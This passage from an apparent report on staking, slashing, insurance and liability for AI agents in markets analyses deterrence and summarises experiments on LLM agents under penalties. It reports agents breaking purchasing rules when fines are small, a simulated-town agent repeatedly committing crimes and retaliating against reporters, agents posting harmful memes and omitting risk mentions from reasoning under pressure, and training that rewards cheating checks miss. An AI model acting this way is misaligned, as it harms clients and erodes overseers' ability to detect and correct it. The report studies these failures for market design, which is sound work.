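Pooling therefore weakens the deterrent. The $376,259 stake is just large enough to deter a lone agent from stealing $100,000. A pool member that steals that amount expects to lose only about $10,000 of its own money, and the other $90,000 of the expected loss falls on its partners. Even if the thief forfeited its whole contribution before its partners lost anything, its expected loss would be only about $30,000. Pooling can work if members know one another well enough to keep thieves out, or can recover the money from a thief afterwards.

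Ruan and Zhang warn that a careless or malicious pool manager could admit weak agents and raise everyone's expected losses. Several members could also fail together on the same mission. Contributors may have trouble avoiding bad managers. In the model in *Staking Pools on Blockchains* (2022), contributors can't tell good pool owners from bad ones, so every pool attracts the same amount of money. Ruan and Zhang suggest publishing a track record for each pool, but leave this to future work.

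One proposal is an insurance fund for honest agents, financed by 1% of task payments and half of all slashed stakes. A human adjudicator must approve each claim, so an agent that loses its stake unfairly could be compensated only if the adjudicator recognizes the mistake.

### When a larger stake makes honesty less attractive

The cost of locking up capital also affects whether an agent cheats. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, where an agent can steal once and restart with almost no reputation, an extra dollar of stake costs a thief one dollar once. It costs an honest agent *a* dollars in every period, where *a* is the cost of locking up a dollar. With a discount factor of δ, those costs are worth *a* / (1 − δ) today. The extra dollar therefore costs the thief more and makes theft less tempting if *a* is less than 1 − δ, but it can cost the honest agent more if *a* is greater than 1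 − δ.

The table applies their formula for reputations that barely change to an agent handling $100,000 per period, with a capital cost of 5%.

| Discount factor | Stake | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | $60,000 | $65,500 | −$5,500 |
| 0.9 | 60% | $30,000 | $5,300 | $24,700 |
| 0.975 | None | $240,000 | $67,300 | $172,700 |
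| 0.975 | 60% | $120,000 | $6,200 | $113,800 |

The stake makes an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 honest when it would otherwise steal. An agent with a discount factor of 0.975 cares enough about future income to be honest anyway, so the stake only makes honesty less valuable to it.

In the second case the agent still doesn't steal. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in this slow-changing version of the model, a larger stake never makes theft worthwhile for an otherwise honest agent. When they solved the full model by computer, with capital costs between 1% and 7.5%, larger stakes generally made theft profitable in fewer situations.

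The proof relies on honest work being profitable. Gatta and colleagues assume that the capital for a dollar of stake costs an agent less than the fee it earns on a dollar of business, and that the stake is smaller than the amount the agent could steal. They acknowledge that very large stakes might be counterproductive if honest agents paid more for capital than they earned in fees, and leave this case to future work.

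False slashes, which the model omits, could bring a market into that range. Suppose the agent above earns $6,000 in fees per period, has a 5% capital cost and loses its stake to a false slash 10% of the time, while the market always detects theft. The discount factor is 0.975.

- With a 30% stake, honest work earns $1,500 per period after both costs, which is worth $60,000 today. Stealing $70,000 leaves $35,000 after the lost stake and the $5,000 cost of restarting, so the agent stays honest.
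- With a 50% stake, honest work loses $1,500 per period, while theft still leaves $15,000. The larger stake has made theft the better choice.

At 70%, theft is no longer profitable either. A real operator would then withdraw its stake and leave, an option the model doesn't include. That would prevent theft by the agent, but the market would lose the agent's honest work.

### Why honest agents may put in less effort

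Gatta and colleagues also find that an agent that always stays honest never works harder when the stake rises, and may work less hard. In their model, good work costs money now but improves the agent's reputation, which brings in more business later. The stake grows with that business. At a 60% stake and a 5% capital cost, the agent earns $3 instead of $6 on an extra $100 of business, so it has less reason to do good work to attract that business. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

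The result depends on three of the model's assumptions. First, stakes are slashed only for theft. If agents could also lose their stakes for poor work, a larger stake would give them a direct reason to take care. Second, the stake is a fixed share of the agent's business. With a flat stake of $50,000, winning more business would not raise the capital cost, and this effect would disappear. Third, the fee rate is fixed, whereas operators in a real market might charge more to cover the cost of their stakes. Gatta and colleagues don't estimate how far effort would fall.

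### Operators that can't raise the money

Large operators can absorb false slashes more easily than small ones. With a 5% false-slash rate, an operator that does 1,000 jobs expects about 50 false slashes and can include the losses in its prices. At the same rate, a small operator that does ten jobs one after another has a 40% chance of losing its stake at least once. If the $50,000 stake was all the money it had, it is out of business, even if its fees would have covered the losses on average.

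Borrowing costs also differ between operators. Locking up $50,000 for 30 days costs $205 at 5% a year and $1,027 at 25%. Operators in poorer countries often face higher rates, if they can borrow at all, and a stake set in dollars can equal many years of their income. A newcomer may have to post more than an established agent and has no past earnings to draw on.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents without assets pledge their reputation, which a default would damage. This would help an established agent with little cash, but a newcomer has no reputation to pledge.

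There is little evidence on how many honest agents would be excluded by stakes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists two tasks for future research: setting slashing rules so that honest agents still choose to take part, and checking that the required stakes don't make participation unprofitable for any type of agent.

### Making stakes cheaper

Gatta and colleagues suggest that the market could invest the stakes and pay interest on them. If an operator's capital costs 10% a year and its stake earns 4%, the net cost is 6%. They also suggest using tokens with few alternative uses, since locking them up costs the holder little. But an operator that doesn't already own such tokens has to buy them with money it could have used elsewhere. Neither measure reduces false slashes. Using one stake for several jobs lowers the capital cost per job, but less money then backs each promise.

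A sponsor could provide the stake instead. *Insured Agents* (Hu and a co-author, 2025) proposes specialized insurers that post stakes for other agents in return for a premium. When an insurer assesses a claim, it can inspect the agent's private records inside protected hardware. With this insurance, an operator who needs a $50,000 stake would pay a premium of a few thousand dollars instead of posting the whole sum. But the insurer loses the stake if the agent cheats, so the agent must face some other penalty, such as much higher premiums or a debt to the insurer.

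In the standard proposed by Hua and colleagues, the underwriter can ask for collateral covering only part of the money at risk. In their example, an agent converts $10 into Canadian dollars, posts $1 of collateral, and the client pays $0.20 for cover. If the agent refuses to post the dollar, the client can still go ahead by formally accepting the whole risk. Agents without capital can therefore find work, at least from clients willing to take that risk. *AgentValve* also lets newcomers enter the market by paying a fee, but only for small first sales.

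More accurate checks reduce the loss from false slashes, which is the largest cost in most of these examples. Suppose the market slashes only if two independent checks both fail the work, each with the 5% and 45% failure rates used at the start of this section. An honest agent then loses its stake 0.25% of the time and a cheating one about 20% of the time. The gap between these rates is about 0.2, half what it was with one check, so the stake doubles to $100,000 and its capital cost over 30 days rises from $411 to $822. But the average loss from false slashes falls from $2,500 to $250, so the total cost drops from $2,911 to $1,072. However, a small operator now has to find $100,000, and the saving is smaller if both checks tend to make the same mistakes. Chishti and colleagues point out that expert reviewers disagree and automated tools raise false alarms, and they want the system to take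 each verifier's past reliability into account.

### Caution and refused jobs

Agents can also change how they work to reduce their risk of false slashes. An auditor might spend an extra $1,000 documenting harmless oddities because this lowers its chance of a false slash from 5% to 2%, even though the longer report is no more useful to the client. The extra work is worthwhile for the auditor once the penalty exceeds $1,000 / 0.03, or about $33,300. Qazi notes that where such defensive options exist, the penalty for failing a check needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Here, deterring the theft takes a penalty of at least $50,000, so any penalty large enough to deter it also encourages the padding.

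Some honest agents may turn down difficult work. If checks wrongly fail 1% of easy audits and 15% of unusual ones, an honest auditor with a $50,000 stake loses an average of $500 per easy job and $7,500 per unusual one. If both jobs pay the same, good auditors will choose the easy one, and the client with the unusual contract may attract only agents that underestimate the risk. The market could let fees rise with difficulty, or require a second review before slashing anyone on a hard job. Cutting the stake on hard jobs would bring the auditors back, but cheats would then lose less when caught on the work that is hardest to check.

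## Whether AI agents change their behaviour when they can be penalised

The stake formulas assume that somebody compares the gain from cheating with the expected loss and picks the better option. An operator can do this, but the agent itself is a language model, which may ignore a penalty it reads about or carry on as before after losing money. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in games and simulated workplaces with imaginary money.

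### A small fine can weaken a firm rule

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee asks which of five suppliers to buy printer toner from. Three suppliers have no environmental certificate, charge $2,800–3,100 and deliver within three days. The two certified suppliers charge $5,200 and $5,800 and take at least a week. The assistant has instructions to watch costs and a note from the legal department about a state rule on certification for purchases over $1,000.

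The researchers worded the rule as a requirement, as a piece of information or as something optional. They combined each wording with four levels of enforcement:

- no mention of a penalty
- a small fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely but possible" audit, or about $480 on average by their estimate
- a medium fine of $4,800 with a "possible" audit, or about $2,400 on average
- a large fine of $7,200 with a "likely" audit, or about $5,760 on average.

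Complying costs at least $2,400 more than buying from the cheapest supplier. An assistant that only minimized costs would therefore ignore the small fine and obey the large one. In Becker's theory, a small fine is a weak deterrent but should still deter more than no fine.

When the rule was a requirement, adding the small fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B and from 83% to 62% in GLM 4.7 Flash. Five models stayed at 100%, and the other four fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. With the large fine, all twelve models complied at least 92% of the time.

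Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The fine apparently turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy.

The averages over all twelve models fit this explanation:

| Wording of the rule | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
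|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Information only | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Explicitly optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

The small fine reduced compliance when the models otherwise mostly followed the rule, but more than doubled compliance when they otherwise mostly ignored it.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the small-fine note lowers the expected penalty. A model told only that certification is compulsory may assume that breaking the rule could be very expensive, whereas the note specifies a modest fine and a low chance of an audit. The researchers always gave the odds of an audit together with the size of the fine, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

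Under either explanation, a stake that is much too small may be worse than a plain prohibition. In the running example, where deterring a $20,000 theft takes a $50,000 stake, an agent with a $5,000 stake would forfeit only $2,000 on average for the theft. An agent that knew this might treat the $2,000 as the price of stealing.

The name of the penalty may matter too. With the medium fine and the rule given as information, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the note called the payment a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge". But it complied 60% of the time when the word was "surcharge", so commercial language in general doesn't seem to explain the lower rate. Each combination had only 25 trials.

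The models also didn't weigh costs reliably. In one version, the assistant had a board policy of minimizing costs and not letting fines override savings when the expected fine was smaller than the extra cost of complying. With the large fine, the expected fine was more than twice that extra cost, so the policy gave no reason to avoid the certified suppliers. Gemini and Gemma still never chose one, and Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 4% of the time, so some models that seem to weigh costs may just be reacting to the word "cost". GPT-OSS-120B chose a certified supplier 88% of the time.

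### Penalties that worked

Large fines raised compliance in most models that didn't already treat the rule as binding. When the legal department presented the rule as information, the large fine raised compliance from 60% to 100% in Grok and from 32% to 92% in Gemma. GLM's compliance rose less, from 19% to 46%.

Models also complied more when told that someone else had been penalised. In one test, the employee mentioned that another office had just paid $4,800 for a similar order. With the small fine in force, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. The other office had paid twice the fine in the assistant's instructions, so the news may have changed the models' estimates of both the risk and the amount. When the employee said instead that the other office had escaped an audit, compliance fell by 28 percentage points in Grok and 41 in Nemotron 3 Super. A market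 could therefore publish each slash and the reason for it, at almost no cost, but widely known violations that go unpunished could reduce compliance.

Penalties may also have restrained most of the agents in a simulated town built by Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*. Ten agents ran on the same Grok model, each with its own personality profile. They could work, talk and vote, and they could also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. Crime paid: intimidating someone earned 80 points of "Influence", which raised an agent's wages. In some versions agents could report a crime, and the offender lost Influence if the report was proven. One agent, called Anchor, committed most of the crimes. These are the totals for five runs of each version in their second study:

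| Version | All crimes | Crimes by the nine agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Reports sometimes proven, as with human witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Reports proven from a signed record of every action | 260 | 9 |
| Software refuses criminal actions | 0 | 0 |

Crimes by the other nine agents fell by more than half with witnesses and by about three quarters with the signed record. Announcing enforcement may have caused the drop, rather than the penalties themselves. Agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and they reported only 16% of crimes in the witness version and 4% in the signed-record version. The runs also varied so much that chance could explain part of the difference.

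Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarize other experiments, whose results are mixed. In *Law in Silico* (2025), models committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions when they expected harsher punishment. In a game where agents decide how much to give one another, the option of paying to punish others helped agents running on one model to keep cooperating. In a simulated marketplace with 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of every trade was more effective than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. The $8 guarantees that kept up product quality in Lei and colleagues' marketplace are closer to a stake than these mechanisms are.

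Shared resources such as fisheries are a classic setting for research on sanctions, because each user gains by taking a little more than their share. Language models manage them badly without help. One study that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite tested 15 models in three scenarios, and 43 of the 45 combinations ended in collapse. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) includes a simulation of such a resource with ten agents. Punishment kept them cooperating for longer, and when the researchers switched it off at step 15, cooperation collapsed and the resource ran down faster. However, these agents followed programmed rules, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model would respond.

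### An agent that kept offending

In their third study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report crimes from anywhere, and the agents reported about a third of them. Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

This is weak evidence that agents ignore adequate penalties. Anchor was asked in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The penalty was also too small to deter even an agent that calculated perfectly. An offender lost 210 points for a proven report of intimidation, but only a third of crimes led to a report. The researchers roughly estimated the expected penalty at 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, compared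 with a gain of 80. At that reporting rate, the penalty would have had to be about 240 points with certain proof, or 500 with witnesses, to cancel out the gain.

Offenders also committed crimes against agents that had reported them, 32 in this study and 61 in the previous one. A market that depends on complaints may need to protect the clients and agents that make them.

In the version where the software refused criminal actions, there were no crimes. The design guarantees this, since a refused action can't take effect. The software blocked 37 attempts in the second study, 36 of them by Anchor. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed its system of rules. They registered their plans in advance and published their code and data.

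In an agent market, software can block a payment to an unapproved address or access to a file that the job doesn't require. Where blocking is possible, it is better than a stake because nobody has to estimate the gain from cheating or prove a violation afterwards. But blocking can't stop an auditor from leaving a flaw out of its report, because submitting a report is a permitted action. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for misleading messages.

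### Why misconduct can follow a penalty

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do right after a penalty. In their simulation, agents earn points by posting memes to online communities. Moderators remove 30% of harmful memes, such as those with slurs or fabricated claims, and the agent then loses points. In a tournament of ten models, agents chose a harmful meme in 63.3% of rounds that followed a removal, compared with 34.5% of other rounds. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal doesn't deter agents from choosing harmful memes.

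The comparison can't show this, because agents that post more harmful memes also have more removals. Suppose one agent chooses a harmful meme 20% of the time and another 90%, and neither reacts to removals. Over 100 rounds each, the first has about 6 removals and the second about 27, so most of the rounds after a removal belong to the second agent. Pooled together, the agents choose a harmful meme in 77% of rounds after a removal and 51% of other rounds, even though neither reacts to removals.

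The real agents' rates ranged from 22% to 92%, so these differences must explain some of the reported gap. They probably don't explain all of it, because if each of the ten agents had kept to its average rate, the removals they received would have produced a gap of only about 50% to 45%. But an agent's rate may also change during the tournament, for example because some events come with more tempting memes. A fairer test would look only at rounds that follow a harmful post. The simulation decides at random which of those posts to remove, so the researchers could compare what the same agent did after a harmful post was removed and after one was not.

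Sakib and colleagues also varied the chance of removal, which is a better test. Under pressure to reach a points target, four models chose harmful memes 8–17 percentage points more often when the chance was 20% instead of 30%. Raising the chance from 30% to 50% had no clear effect, with harmful choices under pressure going from 40.4% to 42.6%.

Harmful memes were already a bad choice at 30%. The best one available earned an average of 2,854 points, compared with 5,425 for the best humorous one. The agents didn't know these figures and apparently expected offensive content to do well. An agent in a market that sets the right stake could likewise still cheat if it overestimates what it can gain.

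A different penalty made the agents behave worse. Sakib and colleagues told some agents that they would have to leave the simulation if they didn't reach 50,000 points. In a controlled test with three models, adding this rule in calm language raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. Threatening language without the rule had no clear effect.

Slashing an agent for failing a job creates similar pressure, which supports the earlier argument that slashing for failure can encourage faked work. The pressure may also make faked work harder to spot. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme, it mentioned a risk in its reasoning every time under normal conditions, but only 43% of the time under pressure.

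### When agents punish one another

Some of the best evidence that punishment works on people comes from public goods games. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that people usually cooperate at first but contribute less over time, and that letting them pay to punish one another can sustain cooperation.

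Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. Players could spend one token to take three away from another player. In earlier experiments with people, this option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. It lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, which gives an agent a reason to contribute less. This is closer to a market with many false slashes than to one with well-aimed penalties. The largest model punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell slightly, by half a token. Punishment also had less room to help, because the models' contributions didn't decline over the ten rounds the way people's do.

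Teo's models are small and old, so the results may not hold for stronger ones. Models trained to reason step by step may avoid settings where they can be penalised. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* often stayed out of a group that could sanction its members and contributed little, while some models without this training joined it and cooperated. Agents that can choose where to work might likewise prefer marketplaces that don't require a stake.

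### Three ways a stake can affect an agent

The first is that the model reads about the stake and takes it into account. Most of these experiments test this. The market has limited control over it, because the operator writes the agent's instructions. In the purchasing experiment with the large fine, a note from a director allowing any supplier reduced compliance from at least 86% to zero in Gemini, Gemma and Grok. When the fine was small and the rule was given as information, an employee's urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model.

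The money also isn't the model's own, so a loss affects its behaviour only as far as its training and instructions make it do so. In the complaint-based reputation experiment by Yang and colleagues, agents kept making false claims while losing sales until they received a note with an instruction to reverse their last change. Okamoto and colleagues recommend giving firm commands, and leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions for models such as Gemini and Gemma. An operator could leave the amount out, but an agent that posts its own stake will know it.

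Penalties can also change an agent's behaviour through training. A developer or operator could train a model with a reward equal to the profit from its jobs minus any slashed stakes. The model would then learn to avoid cheating that lowers its average reward, whether or not it could reason about penalties. The simple learning programs in *AME* became mostly honest through such training, but none of the experiments with language models in this section trained them on penalties.

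Rare penalties would make this kind of training slow. If the market checks one job in a hundred and the detection gap is 0.4, cheating leads to one extra slash per 250 jobs. In nearly all the other jobs, the model earns more by cheating. Training also rewards anything that passes the check, so the model may learn forms of cheating that the check misses. The detection gap would then shrink, and the stake would become too small to deter cheating. Many operators rent their models and can't retrain them. The developers could, but they don't lose the stake.

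The third way is through the operator, who loses the money and can change the agent or withdraw it. The stake formulas fit this case best. An operator also has more influence over the agent than a fine does:

- It can choose a different model. Over all the combinations of wording and fine, compliance in the purchasing experiment ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model.
- It can add a standing order to obey the law whatever users ask. Under pressure from employees, this raised compliance by 76 points in Grok and 63 in Nemotron, though by only 7 in GLM.
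- It can rewrite the agent's profile. All the agents in the simulated town used the same model, so a different profile for Anchor would probably have prevented more crime than the sanctions did.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues likewise expect controls on the owners of agents, including legal liability, to remain useful where sanctions on the agents fail.

An operator that wants honest work from an unreliable agent has to decide how much to spend on preventing misconduct. Suppose an agent leaks a client's data to an outsider on 4% of jobs, which brings the operator nothing, and monitoring at $500 per job would cut that rate to 1%. With a $50,000 stake and a detection gap of 0.4, each leak costs the operator an average of $20,000. Monitoring would then save an average of $600 per job, so the operator would buy it. With a $30,000 stake it would save only $360, and the operator would not.

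At the minimum stake set by the deterrence formula, the expected slashing equals the gain from a theft. An operator that keeps what its agent steals therefore has no financial reason to prevent a theft, even one it never asked for. To give operators a financial reason to supervise their agents, a market has to require a larger stake.

Operators also react more slowly than agents act. If an operator checks the accounts once a week, an agent that reoffends as quickly as Anchor did could harm many clients before anyone changes its instructions. The market should therefore suspend an agent after a slash until its operator has dealt with the cause. Requiring a new stake before the next job pauses the agent only if a person has to approve the payment. An agent with its own wallet could refill the stake within seconds, and the operator might not notice until the wallet was empty.

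## When the possible harm is larger than the stake

Slashing can't take more than the agent posted. Suppose the auditor of the $10 million contract could gain $2 million by leaving a flaw out of its report and exploiting it later. At a detection gap of 0.5, deterring this takes a $4 million stake on a job that pays perhaps $5,000. Locking up $4 million for 90 days at 10% a year costs about $99,000, and if checks wrongly fail 5% of honest audits, false slashes cost another $200,000 on average. If the market accepts a $250,000 stake, the theft costs the operator an average of $125,000 in slashed stake and leaves a profit of almost $1.9 million.

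### Why operators with little to lose take too little care

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" when they can't pay the damages they owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how such people behave. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000, because either one takes everything they have.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses how much care to take. Care costs *x* and lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident. The best level of care for society minimizes

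x + p(x) × harm,

but an injurer who cares only about average results minimizes

x + p(x) × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller).

Injurers with very few assets take no care. Above a certain level of assets, they take more care the more they have to lose. Judgment-proof people, who can't pay in full for the harm they may cause, also take up dangerous activities too often because they bear only part of the expected harm.

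If a court can't reach an operator's other money, the operator can lose only its stake. Suppose its agent has a 2% chance of accidentally causing $1 million of damage, and $5,000 of monitoring would halve that chance. The monitoring prevents $10,000 of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But if the operator forfeits a $100,000 stake after an accident, monitoring saves it only $1,000 on average, so it won't buy it. The stake would have to be at least $500,000 for monitoring to save the operator as much as it costs.

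A smaller stake is enough if careful operators can keep it after an accident. Shavell compares strict liability, under which injurers pay for every accident they cause, with negligence, under which they pay only if they took too little care. Under a negligence rule, the market would return the stake to any operator that had paid for the monitoring. A stake of $250,000 would then be enough, provided the market could verify the monitoring.

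*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money instead of effort. Money spent on care is no longer available to pay damages. This effect probably matters less for a stake, because the market holds the stake separately, so spending on monitoring doesn't reduce it.

### Gains and victims outside the market

The $4 million figure depends on someone knowing about the $2 million. The policy engine has data on the agent's fee, its record and the access the client grants it, but not on a criminal's offer to buy the flaw, a bet that the financial service's token will fall, or a dozen other contracts that copied the same code. These can push the gain above the $10 million in the audited contract.

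Outside gains may also be harder to trace, for example if a stranger exploits the flaw six months later from an unconnected account. A cautious market could set every stake for the worst case, but honest auditors would then have to post larger stakes to guard against temptations that most of them never face.

Stakes can also fail to compensate people who aren't part of the job. If the flaw empties the contract, much of the $10 million may belong to depositors who never hired the auditor. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent's provider lock up money that pays out when the agent breaks a stated promise. Only a registered participant in the session can file a claim, so the depositors would get nothing.

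Sometimes the client wants the agent to cause harm. A client that hires an agent to flood a competitor with fake orders will be happy with the work, so nobody in the market complains and the agent gets its stake back. To cover such cases, the rules would have to let outsiders file claims and specify how those claims rank against the client's when the stake is too small to pay everyone.

### Reducing what the agent can take

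If the audited contract capped withdrawals at $200,000 a day, and its owner could halt it within a day, a thief who attacked only this contract could gain at most $200,000 from the flaw. The required stake would fall from $4 million to $400,000. If a second auditor also had a 60% chance of finding whatever the first one hid, the expected gain would drop to $80,000 and the stake to $160,000.

Even a $160,000 stake would cost an honest auditor about $12,000 in capital costs and false slashes, so the audit fee would have to be far higher than $5,000. The withdrawal limit also requires someone to watch the contract around the clock. The second auditor needs a different operator and preferably a different language model.

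Splitting a job limits what each agent learns. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks requiring little background information are easier to separate and can go to less trusted agents. An agent can translate one clause of an agreement without knowing who signed it. Program audits are harder to split because serious flaws often lie in how the parts work together.

Paying in stages protects the client's fee if someone can check each stage separately. If a client pays for a $60,000 project in twelve equal parts, an agent that disappears can take at most $5,000 for work it hasn't done. Caps on what clients entrust to new accounts also limit losses. Neither measure does much about hidden flaws. Holding back $4,000 of an audit fee for a year also helps little, because it adds only $4,000 to the penalty for a $2 million theft.

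### Insurance that depends on care

Insurance lets operators promise to pay more than they own, because an insurer with many customers can pay a large claim against one of them. But operators with few assets have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for damages that the injurer could not have paid anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance must therefore be compulsory for judgment-proof actors, and cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the problem.

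An agent market could make insurance a condition of entry. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a minimum level of assets, the legal rule that most resembles a stake. Someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000 in damages, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a $5,000 premium, which is closer to the expected harm. A rule requiring $1 million in assets would exclude them even if their work were worth far more than $10,000. This is why the best asset requirement in Shavell's model is always below the full harm.

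Compulsory insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe their precautions and adjust the premium. Otherwise, people with full cover have no reason to take care, and an asset requirement may work better.

AI agents may be easier to assess than human professionals, because an insurer can run the same agent through thousands of tests. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose basing premiums partly on such tests, including deliberate attempts to make the agent fail. They argue that agents change too quickly for past claims to be a good guide to risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents. Such tests can measure how often an agent makes mistakes, but they can't show whether its operator will later tell it to hide a flaw.

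Liability insurance is a poor fit for deliberate theft. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of intentional wrongdoing among six conditions that make a risk insurable. An operator that hid a flaw on purpose could hardly expect its insurer to pay. If the agent hid the flaw without the operator's knowledge, whether the insurer would pay would probably depend on the wording of the policy.

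The "verifiable agent insurance" proposed by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues is closer to a stake than to insurance, because the provider supplies all the money. In their example, the provider of an email assistant deposits 1 ETH and promises to pay 0.1 ETH for each message the assistant sends to anyone outside an approved list. The deposit covers ten payouts, and an eleventh claimant has to wait for the provider to add money. The payout is the same regardless of what the message contained, even if it was a customer database.

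In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the others, a detection gap of about 0.57. It detected only 16–19% of violations in customer-service tasks, where customers often gave permission in ordinary conversation. When the software recorded permissions in a structured form, overall detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms rose only to 7.4%. A dishonest provider can still trigger violations in its own sessions and pay the deposit back to itself before real victims file their claims.

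### Surety bonds

A surety bond is better suited to theft. The surety, usually an insurer or a bank, promises to pay the client if the operator breaks the contract, and then recovers the money from the operator. If a surety charged 1% a year, a $4 million bond for a 90-day audit would cost about $9,900, a tenth of the cost of locking up the money.

A surety can charge so little only if it knows the operator and expects to be able to collect from it. It would probably ask an anonymous operator for $4 million in collateral, the same amount the operator couldn't raise as a stake.

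In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system for settling claims over agents' mistakes in which a surety can post the bond. *The Agent Economy* proposes that insurers pay victims first and then recover the money from the agent's sponsor, its auditor or its stake.

### Policies on sale in 2025 and 2026

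Much of the existing cover for agents' mistakes is unintentional. Trout and colleagues write that most of insurers' exposure to agents comes from ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies, whose premiums don't account for the risk. Some insurers have started to exclude it. According to Leung and colleagues, generative AI exclusions drafted by Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, took effect on 1 January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion in late 2025.

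Specialist insurers now sell separate policies. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it had raised its limit to $25 million per organization and expanded its cover for autonomous agents. AIUC combines insurance with a safety standard and independent audits, in which testers try to make agents leak data or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe the system is, and that a policy could cover a sales agent exposing customers' personal information.

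| Insurer | Product | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | AI liability | Launched April 2025; up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Liability for AI agents | Launched July 2025; up to $50 million; tied to an audit |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | On sale since January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | Launched March 2026 |

Coverage limits across the market range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A policy with one of the higher limits could cover the $4 million audit risk, at least if the loss is accidental. But these insurers need a named organization to assess and charge, so an anonymous operator doing $200 jobs probably couldn't buy a policy.

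A policy may also cover less than advertised. Leung and colleagues examined 26 products and exclusions, using public descriptions because the contracts are generally not public. None of the products covered the combined losses if one model developer's mistake harmed many insured companies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. They suggest catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by the developers, and government support for the largest losses.

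### Making the operator liable

Legal liability puts the operator's other assets at risk as well as its stake. Shavell's 1986 paper gives two conditions for extending liability from an injurer to another party. That party needs assets of its own and some control over the injurer. An operator usually has control over its agent but may not have the assets.

The law doesn't yet clearly assign responsibility for autonomous agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that if liability depends on how closely an operator controls its agent, the operator might escape liability by not controlling it. *Acting with AI* (2026) would treat users as having authorized less control if they have a proper chance to review an agent's actions but knowingly switch it to autonomous mode. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* expects businesses that operate agents to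 blame the model's developer, and developers to reply that the customer set the agent up incorrectly.

Contracts limit what a customer can recover from developers. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. In most cases, an operator that spends $10,000 a year on a model could therefore recover only about $10,000 of a $1 million loss.

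*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving agents their own limited-liability companies, called A-corps. It argues that punishing a human owner doesn't deter harm the owner had no practical way to prevent. Where the owner could have prevented the harm, existing law would often still hold the owner liable. For other harms, an A-corp with $10,000 in its account could pay no more in damages than an agent with a $10,000 stake, unless it also had to carry insurance.

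In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang require a registrar to tie every agent to a responsible human principal. Any tool, service or sub-agent inherits the principal of whoever created it, and the blockchain records every link back to that person. A panel of at least five human adjudicators can slash the stake, reduce the agent's reputation or freeze all of the principal's agents. The penalty therefore falls on someone with legal standing, whom a victim could also sue.

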